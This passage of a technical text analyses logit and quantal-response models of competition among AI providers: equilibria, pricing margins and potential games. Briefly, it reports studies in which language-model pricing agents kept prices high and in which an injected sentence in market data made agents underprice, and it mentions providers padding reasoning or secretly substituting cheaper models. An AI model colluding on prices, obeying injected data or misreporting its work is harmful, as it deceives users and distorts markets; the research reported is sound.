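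The reason is that logit errors depend on differences in profit, while power errors depend on ratios. Suppose rivals pick prices at random, and compare a price of 20 with a price of 95. With one rival, the expected profits are 16 and 4.75. With four rivals, they are 8.2 and 0.0006. The difference in profit shrinks from 11.25 to 8.2, so a logit seller's odds of choosing 20 over 95 fall from 5.4 to 3.4. But the ratio of the profits grows from about 3 to almost 14,000, so a power seller's odds rise from 1.2 to 4.2. In a crowded market, a logit seller expects to earn very little at any price, so it chooses more randomly.

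These are averages of the prices sellers post, but buyers pay the lowest price. With five sellers, it is more likely that at least one price is low. In Wu's logit example, the average lowest price is roughly 26 with two sellers and 13 with five. Buyers gain from the extra competition even though the average posted price rises.

The power form has the advantage of a solution that can be written down. López-Acevedo (1997), in *Quantal Response Equilibria for Posted Offer-Markets*, derives it for sellers with no costs. Measure prices as a fraction of the most that buyers will pay. The density of prices is then proportional to p^λ × (1 − F(p))^((n − 1)λ). Moving the terms in F to one side and integrating gives

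F(p) = 1 − [1 − p^(1 + λ)]^(1 / (1 − (n − 1)λ)),

as long as λ is less than 1/(n − 1). Another seller makes the outer exponent larger, which raises F at every price, so low prices become more likely across the whole range. At λ = 0.15, the exponent is 1.18 with two sellers and 2.5 with five.

López-Acevedo also finds that costs can affect prices in a QRE where they would not in a Nash equilibrium. In one market, two sellers each have one cheap unit and one expensive unit, and buyers want all four. The Nash price is the most that buyers will pay, whatever the two costs are. With power errors, raising the cost of the cheap unit raises prices. This result, too, depends on the form of the errors. The extra cost lowers the profit from every price by the same amount, and subtracting a constant from every payoff does not change logit choices, so logit sellers choosing from a fixed range of prices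 would not react.

Sellers also may not reach a QRE, even though Brouwer's theorem guarantees that one exists. Wu searches for the equilibrium by having sellers respond in each round to the previous round's distribution of prices. With both coefficients at 0.15, the process converges. At 0.4, logit sellers cycle endlessly when there are two, three or four of them and converge when there are five, while under the power form the larger markets cycle.

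### Errors on both sides

McKelvey and Palfrey extended QRE to games played in stages in *Quantal Response Equilibria for Extensive Form Games* (1998), which gives a natural way to let both providers and users err. One solves the game backwards. Users move last, so their shares follow from the logit formula, and those shares determine what each provider expects to earn from each action. Providers then choose noisily based on those expected earnings. Because they choose at the same time, their probabilities must form a fixed point. The model where only users err is the special case in which the providers' coefficient is infinite.

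Providers and users can have different coefficients, and usually should. Suppose that users in the running example keep β = 1 and that providers also have a coefficient of 1 per dollar of profit on a query. Provider 1 then picks its high mode only 52% of the time, and provider 2 picks its low mode only 51% of the time. Their choices are nearly random because the wrong mode costs them only a few cents per query. With a coefficient of 50, the figures rise to 98% and 90%, so provider 2 still spends a tenth of its time offering answers for $12.50 that almost nobody buys.

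A provider sets one mode for thousands or millions of queries rather than choosing afresh for each. Over 1,000 queries, the wrong mode costs provider 1 about $69 and provider 2 about $43. If errors are still around a dollar in size, both providers will almost never choose wrongly. The same coefficient of 1 can therefore describe a company that chooses almost at random or one that is nearly always right, depending on how many queries each decision covers.

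### Is it reasonable for only users to err?

Assuming that users err and providers don't may seem arbitrary, since companies are made up of people, who also make mistakes. *Price Dispersion in the Lab and on the Internet* (Baye and Morgan, 2004) shows that slight irrationality among sellers is enough to explain why shops charge different prices for the same product. In the laboratory markets that Wu analyses, buyers chose the cheaper seller more than 99% of the time. Sellers had a cost of 30 and should have charged about that much, but their prices started at around 60 on average and remained scattered. A model of those markets that allowed errors on only one side would have to assign the errors to the sellers.

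Data from real shops give similar results. Bazenkov, Glamozdina and colleagues (2023), in *Verification of Bounded Rationality Models of Price Dispersion on an Online Marketplace*, collected more than 460,000 price offers for 30 household appliances on a Russian price-comparison site. A QRE in which sellers make errors reproduced the shape of the price distribution about half the time. A model in which sellers were rational and some consumers picked a shop at random did significantly worse.

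Neither result transfers easily to a market for AI services. Wu's buyers compared two prices for the same item, so they had little room for error. A user who wants a medical record interpreted has to judge the quality of an answer, possibly without ever learning whether it was correct. Artola Velasco and colleagues therefore describe their boundedly rational users as having only noisy estimates of what each provider offers. The random shoppers in Bazenkov and colleagues' alternative model have a fixed error rate, so that model's poor fit is only weak evidence against logit demand.

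The best argument for assuming that providers don't err is that companies can test and measure. A provider can try a new setting on a small fraction of its traffic, compare the profits and switch back if they fall. It makes the same decision many times with a lot at stake, whereas a user may choose only once, for a dollar or two, and has little reason to study the choice. Wu's data give some evidence that feedback matters. When sellers could see everyone's prices after each round, the median price fell from 60 to 38 in 15 rounds. When they could see only their own profit, it was still about 50 near the end.

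This defence is limited because higher stakes eliminate errors only if the errors do not grow with the stakes. Goeree and colleagues (2005) cite experiments by Laury and Holt in which choices did not become less variable as payoffs increased. A company can also measure the effect of a small price change much more easily than the effect of a product it has never sold. The assumption of exact providers is therefore most plausible for frequent, reversible decisions, such as how much compute to spend on an answer, and least plausible for rare, expensive ones, such as which model to train.

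## What happens as the coefficient goes to zero or infinity

As β grows, logit shares approach those of the winner-take-all rule, and as β falls to zero, users stop responding to value. The equilibria among providers change less smoothly than the shares do, because even a very small amount of noise can remove an equilibrium that exists when users are perfectly rational.

### Shares at both ends

At β = 0, every weight exp(βV) equals 1, whatever the value V. With N providers and the option to abstain, each option therefore gets 1/(N + 1) of demand. In the running example, each provider would serve a third of users, even if provider 2 chose its high mode.

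When β is slightly above zero, provider i's share is approximately

(1 / (N + 1)) × (1 + β × (Vᵢ − average value)),

where the average covers all N + 1 options. With provider 1 in high mode and provider 2 in low mode, the average is 31 cents. At β = 0.1, provider 1's advantage of 24 cents over that average raises its share from 33.3% to 34.1%. Very noisy users thus reward a provider for beating the average option, whereas nearly rational users reward it only for beating the best alternative.

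For large β, every logit share is within N × exp(−βg) of its winner-take-all value, where g is the gap between the best and second-best values, counting abstaining as an option.

1. Divide the top and bottom of the logit formula by exp(β × best value). The best option now has a weight of 1, and any other option j has a weight of exp(−βdⱼ), where dⱼ is the amount by which its value falls short of the best.
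2. The denominator is 1 plus some positive terms, so it is greater than 1. Option j's share is therefore less than exp(−βdⱼ).
3. Every dⱼ is at least g, so option j's share is less than exp(−βg).
4. There are N options besides the best one, so together they take less than N × exp(−βg). The best option's share falls short of 1 by exactly the amount that the others take.

With provider 1 in high mode and provider 2 in low mode, g is 17.5 cents and N is 2. The table compares the bound with the actual share of demand that provider 1 fails to win.

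| β (per dollar) | Bound | Actual shortfall |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 168% | 59% |
| 10 | 35% | 15% |
| 20 | 6.0% | 2.9% |
| 50 | 0.032% | 0.016% |

The bound is useless at β = 1 because it is at least 100%, and no share can be wrong by more than that. At high β it is about twice the actual shortfall, because it is calculated as if abstaining were as attractive as provider 2.

Artola Velasco and colleagues prove this bound as a lemma, but when they apply it to the market, they measure the gap between the two best providers. This gives the wrong answer if users' second-best option is to abstain. For example, when both providers are in high mode, the gap between them is $11.15, which at β = 1 would imply an error of at most 0.003%. But provider 1's offer is only 55 cents better than abstaining, so 37% of users abstain. Including V0 among the values fixes this, provided that no offer is worth exactly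 V0.

### Why convergence is slow near a tie

To keep the error below some level ε, it is enough to have

β ≥ ln(N/ε) / g.

*Universal Approximation with Softmax Attention* (2025), which studies a component of AI language models that uses the same formula, gives this condition in slightly different notation. If the best two options differ by 17.5 cents, an error of 1% requires a β of about 30, and an error of 0.1% requires only about 43. The gap has a much larger effect, since halving it doubles the β required. With a gap of half a cent, an error of 1% requires a β of about 1,060.

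No single β is high enough to send nearly all demand to the better offer in every possible pair, because two offers whose values differ by 1/β always split their joint demand 73 to 27. That difference is 2 cents at β = 50 and a tenth of a cent at β = 1,000.

As β rises, poor options lose their users much sooner than close rivals do. In the earlier variation where provider 2's low mode is 59% accurate, that mode is worth $0.555, half a cent more than provider 1's high mode. At β = 10, only 0.2% of users abstain, but provider 2 leads provider 1 by just 51% to 49%. Its lead grows to 56% to 44% at β = 50, and at β = 1,000 it gets over 99% of the market.

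When two offers are worth the same, the log-odds between them are β × 0, so they have equal shares at every β. Goeree and colleagues show this in a graph of the choice between two options, where the curve gets steeper as the coefficient rises but always passes through one half where the payoffs are equal. If m options tie for best, each one's share approaches 1/m as β goes to infinity. *PENCIL* (2025), a paper on memory in language models, includes a short proof that divides the numerator and denominator by the best option's weight, leaving a denominator of m plus terms that shrink to zero.

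The logit limit therefore matches the even split that Wei and colleagues use for ties. Artola Velasco and colleagues use a different formula, under which two tied leaders would both get nothing. This is one reason they assume that providers never tie.

A market with a large β can still be far from the winner-take-all limit. Artola Velasco and colleagues base their choice of β = 1,000 on experiments with games, which found coefficients between 4 and 16 when payoffs run from 0 to 1. Users in their simulated markets typically get about half a cent of value per query, so they divide these figures by $0.005 to get 800 to 3,200 per dollar. But most of the nine providers in one of these markets offer similar values, and at β = 1,000, a provider that is better by a tenth of a cent gets only 2.7 times as many customers as its rival. In the running example, where the best offer is worth $1.09, the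 same conversion gives a β of roughly 4 to 15 per dollar.

### From shares to equilibria

If logit shares approach winner-take-all shares, we might expect the providers' equilibria to do the same, and Theorem 3 of *Test-Time Compute Games* proves one direction of this. For any given set of providers, there is a finite β₀ such that, for every β above β₀, every pure equilibrium with noisy users is also a pure equilibrium with perfectly rational users.

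The proof depends on each provider having finitely many modes. The running example has four combinations of modes, and the gap between the best two options is 71 cents, $1.09, 17.5 cents or 55 cents. There are no ties, so the smallest gap, 17.5 cents, gives a bound on the error in the shares that holds for all four combinations at once. Mathematicians call this *uniform convergence*. If providers could set any price, their offers could come arbitrarily close to a tie, and no such bound would exist.

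The rest of the argument goes as follows.

1. The largest margin in the example is $2.50, so replacing rational users with noisy ones changes any payoff by less than 2.50 × 2 × exp(−0.175β) dollars.
2. Let D be the smallest positive difference between two payoffs that the same provider can receive from rational users. Provider 1 can receive $0.0625 or $0.25, and provider 2 always receives nothing, so D is $0.1875.
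3. Choose β₀ so that the change in step 1 is at most half of D. Here that means 5 × exp(−0.175β₀) = 0.09375, which gives β₀ = ln(53.3)/0.175, or about 22.7 per dollar.
4. Now take a combination of modes that is an equilibrium at some β above β₀, and suppose that it is not an equilibrium with rational users. Some provider could then gain at least D by switching modes if users were rational.
5. With noisy users, each of the two payoffs in that comparison differs from its rational-user counterpart by less than D/2. The switch would therefore still be profitable, which contradicts the assumption that the combination is an equilibrium at β.

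The β₀ from this calculation is often much higher than necessary. In the running example, provider 1 prefers its high mode at every β. That mode is worth more to users than either alternative, so it attracts at least a third of them and earns at least 8.3 cents per query, whereas low mode would earn at most 6.25 cents even with the entire market. Provider 1 therefore uses high mode in any equilibrium, while provider 2 could use either mode. Both combinations are equilibria with rational users, so the theorem's conclusion holds at every β.

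The variation with the 59% accurate low mode does need a high β₀. With rational users, its only equilibrium has both providers in low mode. But at β = 50, provider 1 keeps 44% of the market in high mode and earns 10.9 cents per query, whereas it would earn at most 6.25 cents in low mode. It switches to low mode only when its high mode would attract less than a quarter of users, which happens when exp(0.005β) exceeds 3, or β is above about 220. Below that, noisy users produce an equilibrium that rational users would not, because the two offers are nearly equal.

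### Equilibria that disappear with a little noise

The converse of Theorem 3 is false, because an equilibrium with rational users may stop being one when users are slightly noisy. In the running example, high mode for both providers is an equilibrium with rational users because provider 2 earns nothing in either mode. At β = 10, provider 2 still earns practically nothing in high mode, but switching to low mode would bring it 15% of the market and 1.8 cents per query. High mode for both providers is therefore no longer an equilibrium, while the equilibrium with provider 2 in low mode remains.

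The proof cannot be reversed because it shows only that positive differences in payoff stay positive. If switching modes would lower a provider's payoff by at least D when users are rational, it still lowers the payoff when β is above β₀. But if switching would leave the payoff unchanged when users are rational, any change in the payoffs can make it profitable.

An equilibrium is *strict* if every player would lose by changing its action. Yi (1999) notes in *A Quantal Response Equilibrium Model of Order Statistic Games* that strict equilibria remain strict after small changes in payoffs. This does not help in the compute game with rational users, where no pure equilibrium is strict if a losing provider has more than one mode. That provider serves nobody, so it can switch modes without lowering its payoff.

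Noise acts as a tie-breaker for these losing providers. When β is high and the market leader serves nearly everyone, a losing provider's mode has almost no effect on the denominator of the logit formula. The logarithm of its payoff is therefore approximately

ln(margin) + βV + a constant.

Provider 2's high mode has 20 times the margin of its low mode, which adds ln(20), or about 3, to this sum, but it is worth $10.975 less to users, which subtracts 10.975β. As β rises, the difference in value eventually outweighs any fixed difference in margin, so every losing provider makes whichever of its offers users value most. The leader does what it would do if users were rational. If each provider's modes all differ in value, only one equilibrium remains once β is high enough.

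This selection also explains why a losing provider would keep a good offer on the market. In the 59% variation, provider 1 stays in low mode only because it would otherwise lose its users to provider 2, which is also in low mode. Provider 2 gains from staying in low mode only if users are noisy rather than rational, because some of them then choose it by mistake.

However, the incentive can be too small to matter in practice. In the original example, provider 2's low mode earns it about $20 per million queries at β = 50 and about $3 per billion at β = 100. In the 59% variation at β = 300, provider 2's share is less than one in 10⁶⁹, so it would have no customers in any real market. A slight cost of changing modes, or a slight error by the provider, would outweigh such incentives. Selection by noise is therefore a more convincing prediction when β is moderate than when it is very large, although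 the mathematical argument applies to both.

### Selection when every player errs

Similarly, when all the players are noisy, as in a quantal response equilibrium, McKelvey and Palfrey proved that logit equilibria approach Nash equilibria as errors vanish, though some Nash equilibria may not be reached this way. If an action's payoff is lower than another's by a fixed amount d, the odds of choosing it over the other are exp(−βd), which goes to zero as β grows. The limit is a Nash equilibrium because only best replies keep a positive probability.

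Solan and Solan (2019), in *Logit Equilibrium as an Approximation of Nash Equilibrium*, show that when β is large, every Nash equilibrium, including those left out, is close to a logit equilibrium of a slightly different game. The same idea works in the running example, although only users err there. At β = 50, a subsidy of just over $20 per million queries for staying in high mode would restore the equilibrium in which both providers use high mode.

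Every strict equilibrium is the limit of some sequence of logit equilibria as the noise vanishes, so taking this limit does not select among them. To get a single prediction, McKelvey and Palfrey start at β = 0, where every player chooses all actions equally often, and follow the equilibrium continuously as β increases. In almost all finite games, this path leads to a single Nash equilibrium.

In the earlier example, each of the two colleagues earns 0.6 from low effort. High effort earns 1.2 if the other also works hard and 0.2 if not. At β = 0, each works hard half the time, so high effort earns 0.7 on average, more than the 0.6 from low effort. As β increases, both work hard more often, and the path ends with both always doing so. If low effort earned 0.8 instead, the path would end with neither working hard, even though both would earn more, 1.2 each, if they worked hard. In both cases,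 the path leads to the action that is better against a colleague who chooses at random. Economists call this equilibrium *risk-dominant*. *A dynamic homotopy interpretation of the logistic quantal response equilibrium correspondence* proves a general version of this result.

Experiments give reason to doubt such predictions. Yi studies games in which players choose an effort level, prefer a higher group result (such as the group's median effort) and lose money if their own effort is far from it. Any effort level is an equilibrium if everyone chooses it. When players can choose from a continuous range of efforts, the logit model predicts that only the most efficient equilibrium, with everyone at the maximum, remains as noise vanishes. But when Van Huyck, Battalio and Beil ran median games in 1991 with a small number of effort levels, groups settled on their first-round median, which was usually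 inefficient. Yi concludes that the logit model misses something important about how these groups behaved, although the coarser choice of efforts may explain part of the difference. This objection applies less to the tie-breaking in the compute game, because that depends on the customers a provider gains and not on how players reached an equilibrium.

### When users are very noisy

At β = 0, a provider's mode has no effect on its share, so each provider chooses the mode with the largest margin. In the compute game, that is always the mode with the most compute. Any provider that chose differently would earn strictly less, so the same equilibrium holds when β is slightly above zero.

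In the running example, provider 2 therefore sells its $12.50 answers. It earns 20 times as much per sale in high mode as in low mode, so switching to high mode is profitable as long as at least a twentieth of its customers would stay. The table gives provider 2's share and profit per query in each mode, with provider 1 in high mode and V0 = 0.

| β (per dollar) | Low mode: share | Low mode: profit | High mode: share | High mode: profit |
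|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33.3% | 4.2¢ | 33.3% | 83.3¢ |
| 0.1 | 33.5% | 4.2¢ | 14.4% | 36.0¢ |
| 0.2 | 33.7% | 4.2¢ | 5.4% | 13.4¢ |
| 0.3 | 33.9% | 4.2¢ | 1.9% | 4.7¢ |
| 0.4 | 34.1% | 4.3¢ | 0.6% | 1.6¢ |

The switch happens between β = 0.3 and β = 0.4. To find the exact point, set the two profits equal:

2.50 × exp(−10.6β) / (1 + exp(0.55β) + exp(−10.6β)) = 0.125 × exp(0.375β) / (1 + exp(0.55β) + exp(0.375β)).

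Collecting the terms and taking logarithms gives

10.975β = ln(20) + ln[(1 + exp(0.55β) + exp(0.375β)) / (1 + exp(0.55β) + exp(−10.6β))].

β appears on both sides, but the right-hand side barely changes with it, so a few rounds of substitution are enough. At β = 0.3, the fraction in square brackets is 3.298/2.221, or 1.485, and its logarithm is 0.396. Since ln(20) is 2.996, the next estimate of β is 3.391/10.975 = 0.3090. Substituting that value gives 0.3092, and further rounds leave it unchanged to four decimal places. The ratio of the high-mode profit to the low-mode profit falls steadily as β rises, so this is the only crossing.

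When β is below about 0.31 per dollar, the only equilibrium has both providers in high mode. At any finite β above that, the only equilibrium has provider 2 in low mode. With perfectly rational users, both outcomes are equilibria. Provider 2 can therefore end up offering $12.50 answers at either extreme. Very noisy users buy enough of them to make high mode profitable, while perfectly rational users buy nothing from provider 2 in either mode, so it gains nothing by switching.

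Reaching this threshold takes a great deal of noise. At β = 0.31, users' errors have a standard deviation of over $4 per offer, although even a perfectly accurate answer would be worth only $2. A user who knew the price was $12.50 could not make a mistake large enough to justify buying. The logit formula allows the purchase because it applies the error to the offer's overall value, including its price. This is less implausible when users pay for hidden intermediate text and may learn the cost only from the bill, but users who see such a bill are unlikely to repeat the mistake for long.

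## Price competition when users are noisy

In the compute game, a provider can raise its price only by using more compute, but most companies can change a price without changing the product. If providers can set prices freely, the noise in users' choices determines how far prices rise above cost.

If users are perfectly rational, two providers with the same quality and cost undercut each other until both charge exactly that cost, as Bertrand described. Under the logit rule, a slightly lower price attracts only a few more users, so undercutting stops being profitable while prices are still above cost.

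### The margin formula

Take a provider with a constant cost per query, a margin m and a market share s. Each extra dollar of price takes a dollar off the value of its offer, so its share falls at the rate βs(1 − s). A small price increase therefore earns the provider a little more from the s users who stay and loses it m on each of the users who leave. At the best price, the gain and the loss are equal:

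s = m × βs(1 − s), which gives m = 1 / (β(1 − s)).

The share on the right depends on the price, so the equation still has to be solved for the price. Rearranging it gives m(1 − s) = 1/β, so the profit per potential user, ms, equals m − 1/β.

If N providers are identical and nobody can abstain, each has a share of 1/N, and the formula becomes

m = N / (β(N − 1)).

At β = 10 per dollar, the margin is 20 cents with two providers, 15 cents with three and 12.5 cents with five.

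For any fixed number of providers, as long as there are at least two, the margin goes to zero as β goes to infinity, as in Bertrand's market. But if β stays fixed and the number of providers grows, the margin falls only to 1/β. At β = 10, a hundred providers would still charge 10.1 cents above cost. Each would earn only a small share of the profit from noise, because they split the market a hundred ways, but users as a group would pay almost as much above cost as they would with ten providers.

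This result depends on the Gumbel distribution. When N offers have equal value, a user's favourite looks better than the runner-up by an average of N × ln(N/(N − 1))/β. This gap is 1.39/β with two offers and never falls below 1/β however many there are, so every provider has customers who clearly prefer it. If errors were spread evenly over a range of width w, the margin would be w/N, which shrinks towards zero as more providers enter. The table compares the two cases when the errors have the same standard deviation, $1.28.

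| Providers | Margin with Gumbel errors (β = 1) | Margin with evenly spread errors |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | $2.00 | $2.22 |
| 10 | $1.11 | $0.44 |
| 100 | $1.01 | $0.04 |

With normal errors, as in probit, the margin also goes to zero as the number of providers grows, though slowly. The logit rule is therefore a reasonable guide to prices in a market with two or three providers, but questionable when there are hundreds.

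As β falls towards zero, margins grow without bound. Letting users abstain lowers margins but does not cap them, because 1 − s is less than 1, so the margin is always above 1/β. Suppose two providers each sell a service that is worth $2 to users and costs $1 to provide, and abstaining is worth nothing. At β = 0.1, each provider would charge about $13.40, and 39% of users would buy from one of them. As with provider 2's $12.50 answers, users would have to make implausibly large errors for this to happen.

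### Unequal providers

Free pricing also eliminates the wasted computation in the running example at every β, because a provider no longer needs a more expensive mode to earn a higher margin. Whatever value a provider offers its users, its margin is quality minus cost minus that value, so it earns most in the mode with the largest difference between quality and cost. That is low mode for both provider 1 ($1.15, against $0.80 in high mode) and provider 2 ($0.50, against −$8.10).

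The table gives equilibrium prices and profits (profits are in cents per potential user). Provider 1 has a cost of $0.25 and provider 2 a cost of $0.50.

| β (per dollar) | Provider 1: price | Share | Profit | Provider 2: price | Share | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1.74 | 33% | 48.8¢ | $1.77 | 21% | 27.0¢ |
| 3 | $1.03 | 57% | 45.1¢ | $0.93 | 23% | 10.1¢ |
| 10 | $0.86 | 83% | 50.5¢ | $0.62 | 16% | 1.9¢ |
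| 50 | $0.85 | 97% | 58.3¢ | $0.52 | 3% | 0.07¢ |
| Infinite | $0.90 | 100% | 65.0¢ | $0.50 | 0% | 0¢ |

In the last row, provider 2 charges its cost and offers users $0.50 of value. Provider 1 can match that at $0.90, so it wins every user by charging slightly less. Its profit is its advantage over provider 2, $1.15 minus $0.50, or $0.65. As users become more accurate, provider 2's profit falls steadily, while provider 1's falls and then rises. This is because noise lets provider 1 charge a higher margin but also sends some of its customers to a worse competitor.

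### Why there is exactly one price equilibrium

With one product per provider, the logit rule always gives exactly one pure equilibrium, which makes these prices a stronger prediction than they would be with several equilibria or none.

1. Hold the other prices fixed. As a provider raises its price, both m and 1 − s increase, so βm(1 − s) increases as well, from zero at cost to any level. Profit rises while this product is below 1 and falls once it is above 1. Each provider therefore has a single best price.
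2. Let H be the denominator of the logit formula, the sum of exp(βV) over all options. A provider's share is its own weight divided by H, so for any given H only one margin satisfies the margin formula. If H is higher, that margin is lower. So is the provider's share, because the formula can be rearranged to s = 1 − 1/(βm).
3. All the shares, including that of the users who abstain, must add up to one. If H is very small, the shares from step 2 add up to more than one, and if H is very large, they add up to almost nothing. The total falls continuously in between, so it equals one at a single value of H, which determines every price.

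The argument works because rivals' prices affect a provider only through H. Economists call a game with this property *aggregative*. Nocke and Schutz (2018), in *Multiproduct-Firm Oligopoly*, use the property to prove that an equilibrium exists for a broad class of demand systems that includes logit.

Earlier proofs used a different method. In *Aggregation and Imperfect Competition*, Caplin and Nalebuff (1991) gave general conditions for a pure price equilibrium that cover both random choice and models in which customers live in different places. They showed that each firm's profit has a single peak in its own price, as in step 1. Simon Anderson, André de Palma and Jacques-François Thisse reviewed the results for logit demand in a 1992 book.

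Companies with several products are harder to analyse because a company's profit, as a function of all its prices, often fails the single-peak condition (quasi-concavity) even under plain logit, as Nocke and Schutz point out. In *On Price Equilibrium with Multi-Product Firms*, Sándor (2004) wrote that nobody had published a proof for this case, although economists regarded the model as well behaved, and he provided one. The margin formula barely changes. The company charges the same dollar margin on all its products, and s becomes their combined share. A company with several products charges more because some customers who leave one of its products move to another.

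The clone problem therefore affects prices as well as shares. In the earlier example, two providers each offer a service that is worth $2 to users and costs $1 to provide. If β is 4 and one provider lists its service under two names, its equilibrium price rises from $1.47 to $1.54 and its profit rises from 22 to 29 cents per potential user. Its rival's profit falls from 22 to 18 cents.

### What can fail when users differ

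Under mixed logit, where groups of users value the offers differently, there may be no pure-strategy price equilibrium. A provider's profit can peak at two different prices, a high one aimed at users who strongly prefer it and a low one aimed at everyone else.

For example, suppose the cost is $1, β is 20 and users form three equal groups. One group values only provider 1's service, another values only provider 2's, and the third values both, in each case at $2. No pair of prices is then stable. The only candidate for an equilibrium with equal prices is $1.30, where each provider earns 15 cents per potential user. But either could raise its price to $1.86, keep almost all of the group that values only its service, and earn 27 cents. The other would then do best to charge about $1.76, and the first would gain by undercutting it. The two would keep undercutting each other until one price was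 below about $1.52, when the other provider would do better to return to $1.86.

*Price Competition Under Mixed Multinomial Logit Demand Functions* gives a condition that rules out such cycles. An equilibrium exists if no provider would win more than half of any group at a margin of 2/β, even with its rivals at their highest possible prices. In the example, 2/β is 10 cents, and at that margin each provider would serve almost its entire loyal group, so the condition fails. The condition is easy to meet when many similar companies serve each group, but less likely to hold for AI services if, say, programmers overwhelmingly prefer one model.

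### A duopoly used to test pricing algorithms

A pair of identical providers with β = 4 is a common test case in research on pricing software, because of Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*. As in the example above, quality is $2, cost is $1 and V0 is 0. The competitive price is about $1.473, which is easy to check:

- At that price, each offer has a value of $0.527 and a weight of exp(4 × 0.527) = 8.23.
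- Each provider's share is 8.23 / (1 + 8.23 + 8.23), or 47.1%. The remaining 5.7% of users abstain.
- The margin formula then gives 1 / (4 × 0.529) = $0.473, which matches the price.

Each provider earns 22.3 cents per potential user. With perfectly rational users, both would charge $1 and earn nothing.

If the two providers instead set prices to maximise their joint profit, as one company with two products would, their margin would depend on their combined share, and each would charge $1.925. At that price, each offer has a weight of exp(4 × 0.075) = 1.35, the combined share is 2.70 / 3.70 = 73%, and the margin is 1 / (4 × 0.27), or about $0.925. Each provider earns 33.7 cents. This is not an equilibrium, because either could cut its price to $1.66 and earn 41.2 cents, leaving the other with 20.1 cents.

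*Market Signal Injection* (Lee and Park, 2026) reports the same two prices and a competitive price of $1.370 with three providers. With very many providers, the price would approach $1.25.

Users' noise or differing tastes raise the price from $1 to $1.47, but only coordination between the sellers could raise it from $1.47 to $1.925. To study the second increase, Calvano and colleagues let two programs set prices by *Q-learning*, a trial-and-error method that keeps a running estimate of how much each action earns in each situation. Over hundreds of thousands of rounds or more, the programs learned to earn profits 70% to 90% of the way from the competitive level to the joint maximum, which would mean prices of roughly $1.70 to $1.80 if both charged the same. They kept prices high by responding to any cut with a temporary price war. When the programs were set to give much less weight to future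 profits, their profits fell to 16% of the way, close to ordinary competition.

Pricing algorithms can coordinate on high prices even without noise among users. In *How language model agents reshape price competition*, Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026) ran repeated winner-take-all markets in which conventional learning algorithms mostly ended up pricing near cost. Language models kept prices high in these markets when they were given the raw record of recent rounds, including their rivals' prices, and chose a new price every round. When models were given only summaries and updated their pricing plans periodically, their prices moved towards cost in competition with copies of themselves. High prices are therefore weak evidence of a low β in a market where algorithms set prices.

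Algorithms can also price too low. In Lee and Park's version of the logit duopoly, agents based on Gemma-2 9B, a small Google model, normally earned slightly less than the competitive profit. When the researchers added a sentence to one agent's market data saying that the market was stagnating, the two sellers lost an average of about 22 cents per potential user, although demand had not changed.

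### Do sellers gain by confusing buyers?

If noise raises margins, sellers may want to keep it high. For the identical providers in the duopoly, the gain is substantial.

| β (per dollar) | Price | Each provider's share | Abstaining | Each provider's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | $1.25 | 49.9% | 0.1% | 12.5¢ |
| 4 | $1.47 | 47.1% | 5.7% | 22.3¢ |
| 2 | $1.80 | 37.5% | 25.1% | 29.9¢ |
| 1 | $2.40 | 28.6% | 42.7% | 40.1¢ |

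Each time β halves, both providers earn more, although fewer people buy. At β = 1, both charge more than the service is worth to an average user, and some users still buy.

Sellers of AI services can make their offers hard to compare in many ways, such as billing for hidden text, changing how much a model reasons from one query to the next, or using units of text that differ between companies. Artola Velasco and colleagues cite several studies of related incentives to overstate how much text a model produced, pad its reasoning or secretly substitute a cheaper model. These studies show that such conduct can be profitable, but not that it is common. β also doesn't quite capture this conduct, because a lower β makes users misjudge every offer in both directions, while a provider that secretly substitutes a cheaper model makes its offer look better than it is.

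The incentive to confuse users is also weaker for a provider that is better than its rivals. In the running example, provider 1 earns 65 cents when users are perfectly accurate and less at every other β in the table. It would prefer more confusion only if it could push β below about 0.5. A company with a clear lead should want benchmarks, free trials and simple prices, while its weaker competitors should want the opposite. Even when providers are evenly matched, one that has just improved its product or cut its price wants users to notice. Users may also avoid an offer because they find it hard to judge, which the logit rule leaves out.

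Third parties can also make the comparison for users. *Learning the Cost of Reliable Inference* (2026) proposes a platform that sends a user's queries to competing AI providers and guarantees a level of quality. In the long run, almost all queries go to the cheapest provider that meets the standard, and its average profit per query approaches the difference between its cost and that of the next cheapest. If the two costs are equal, this profit approaches zero, as in Bertrand's result. But when one provider has a large cost advantage, users may pay more than under today's fixed prices. Similarly, in the running example, provider 1 charges $0.86 at β = 10 and $0.90 when users make no errors.

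It is hard to tell from market data how much of a margin comes from confusion, because the margin formula is the same whether ε is a mistake or a real difference in taste. A company can also raise its margin without misleading anyone, by making its product more distinctive. *Demand for LLMs* (2025) finds patterns of use that suggest real differences between models, since otherwise the most capable model at each price would take nearly all the demand. It does not establish how users respond to price, which researchers could learn only by observing price changes for a given model.

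Economists who lack such data often use the pricing equations to infer unknown quantities from observed prices. Federgruen and Lu (2013), in *Price Competition under Subsidization*, assumed that premiums in the American Medicare insurance market were equilibrium prices and used them to estimate insurers' costs. If an AI provider's cost is known, one could instead estimate β from its margin and market share. A margin of 50 cents per query and a share of 20% would imply a β of 2.5 per dollar. But this estimate would be wrong if the provider were coordinating with its rivals or still setting a low price to attract users, and the calculation would not reveal the error.

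## The potential function behind logit competition

Under the logit rule, rivals affect a provider only through the formula's denominator, which is the same for every provider. In the price game, this was enough to prove that there is exactly one equilibrium. It also lets us write a *potential*, a single function of all the providers' actions that rises whenever one provider makes a profitable change. The compute game has a potential, so it always has a pure equilibrium, and providers who keep making profitable changes one at a time eventually reach one.

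### Kinds of potential

Robert Rosenthal introduced the idea of a potential function in 1973, and Dov Monderer and Lloyd Shapley developed the general theory in *Potential Games* (1996). Suppose one provider changes its action and the others keep theirs. Let ΔU be the change in that provider's payoff and ΔΦ the change in some function Φ of all providers' actions.

- Φ is an *exact potential* if ΔΦ = ΔU for every such change.
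- Φ is an *ordinal potential* if ΔΦ is positive exactly when ΔU is positive.
- Φ is a *generalized ordinal potential* if ΔΦ is positive whenever ΔU is positive. It may also rise when the provider gains nothing.

An exact potential satisfies all three definitions, but a generalized ordinal potential is enough to guarantee a pure equilibrium in a finite game. Because there are finitely many combinations of actions, Φ reaches its maximum at one of them. No provider can profit by changing its action there, since a profitable change would raise Φ above its maximum.

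For the same reason, better-response dynamics must stop. Each profitable change raises Φ, so the market can never return to a combination it has left, and the changes eventually run out. They stop only when no provider can profit from another change, which is the definition of a pure equilibrium. Yildiz (2024) notes in the lecture slides *Potential Games* that a sequence of profitable changes is therefore no longer than the number of combinations. The running example has four combinations, so the market stops after at most three changes.

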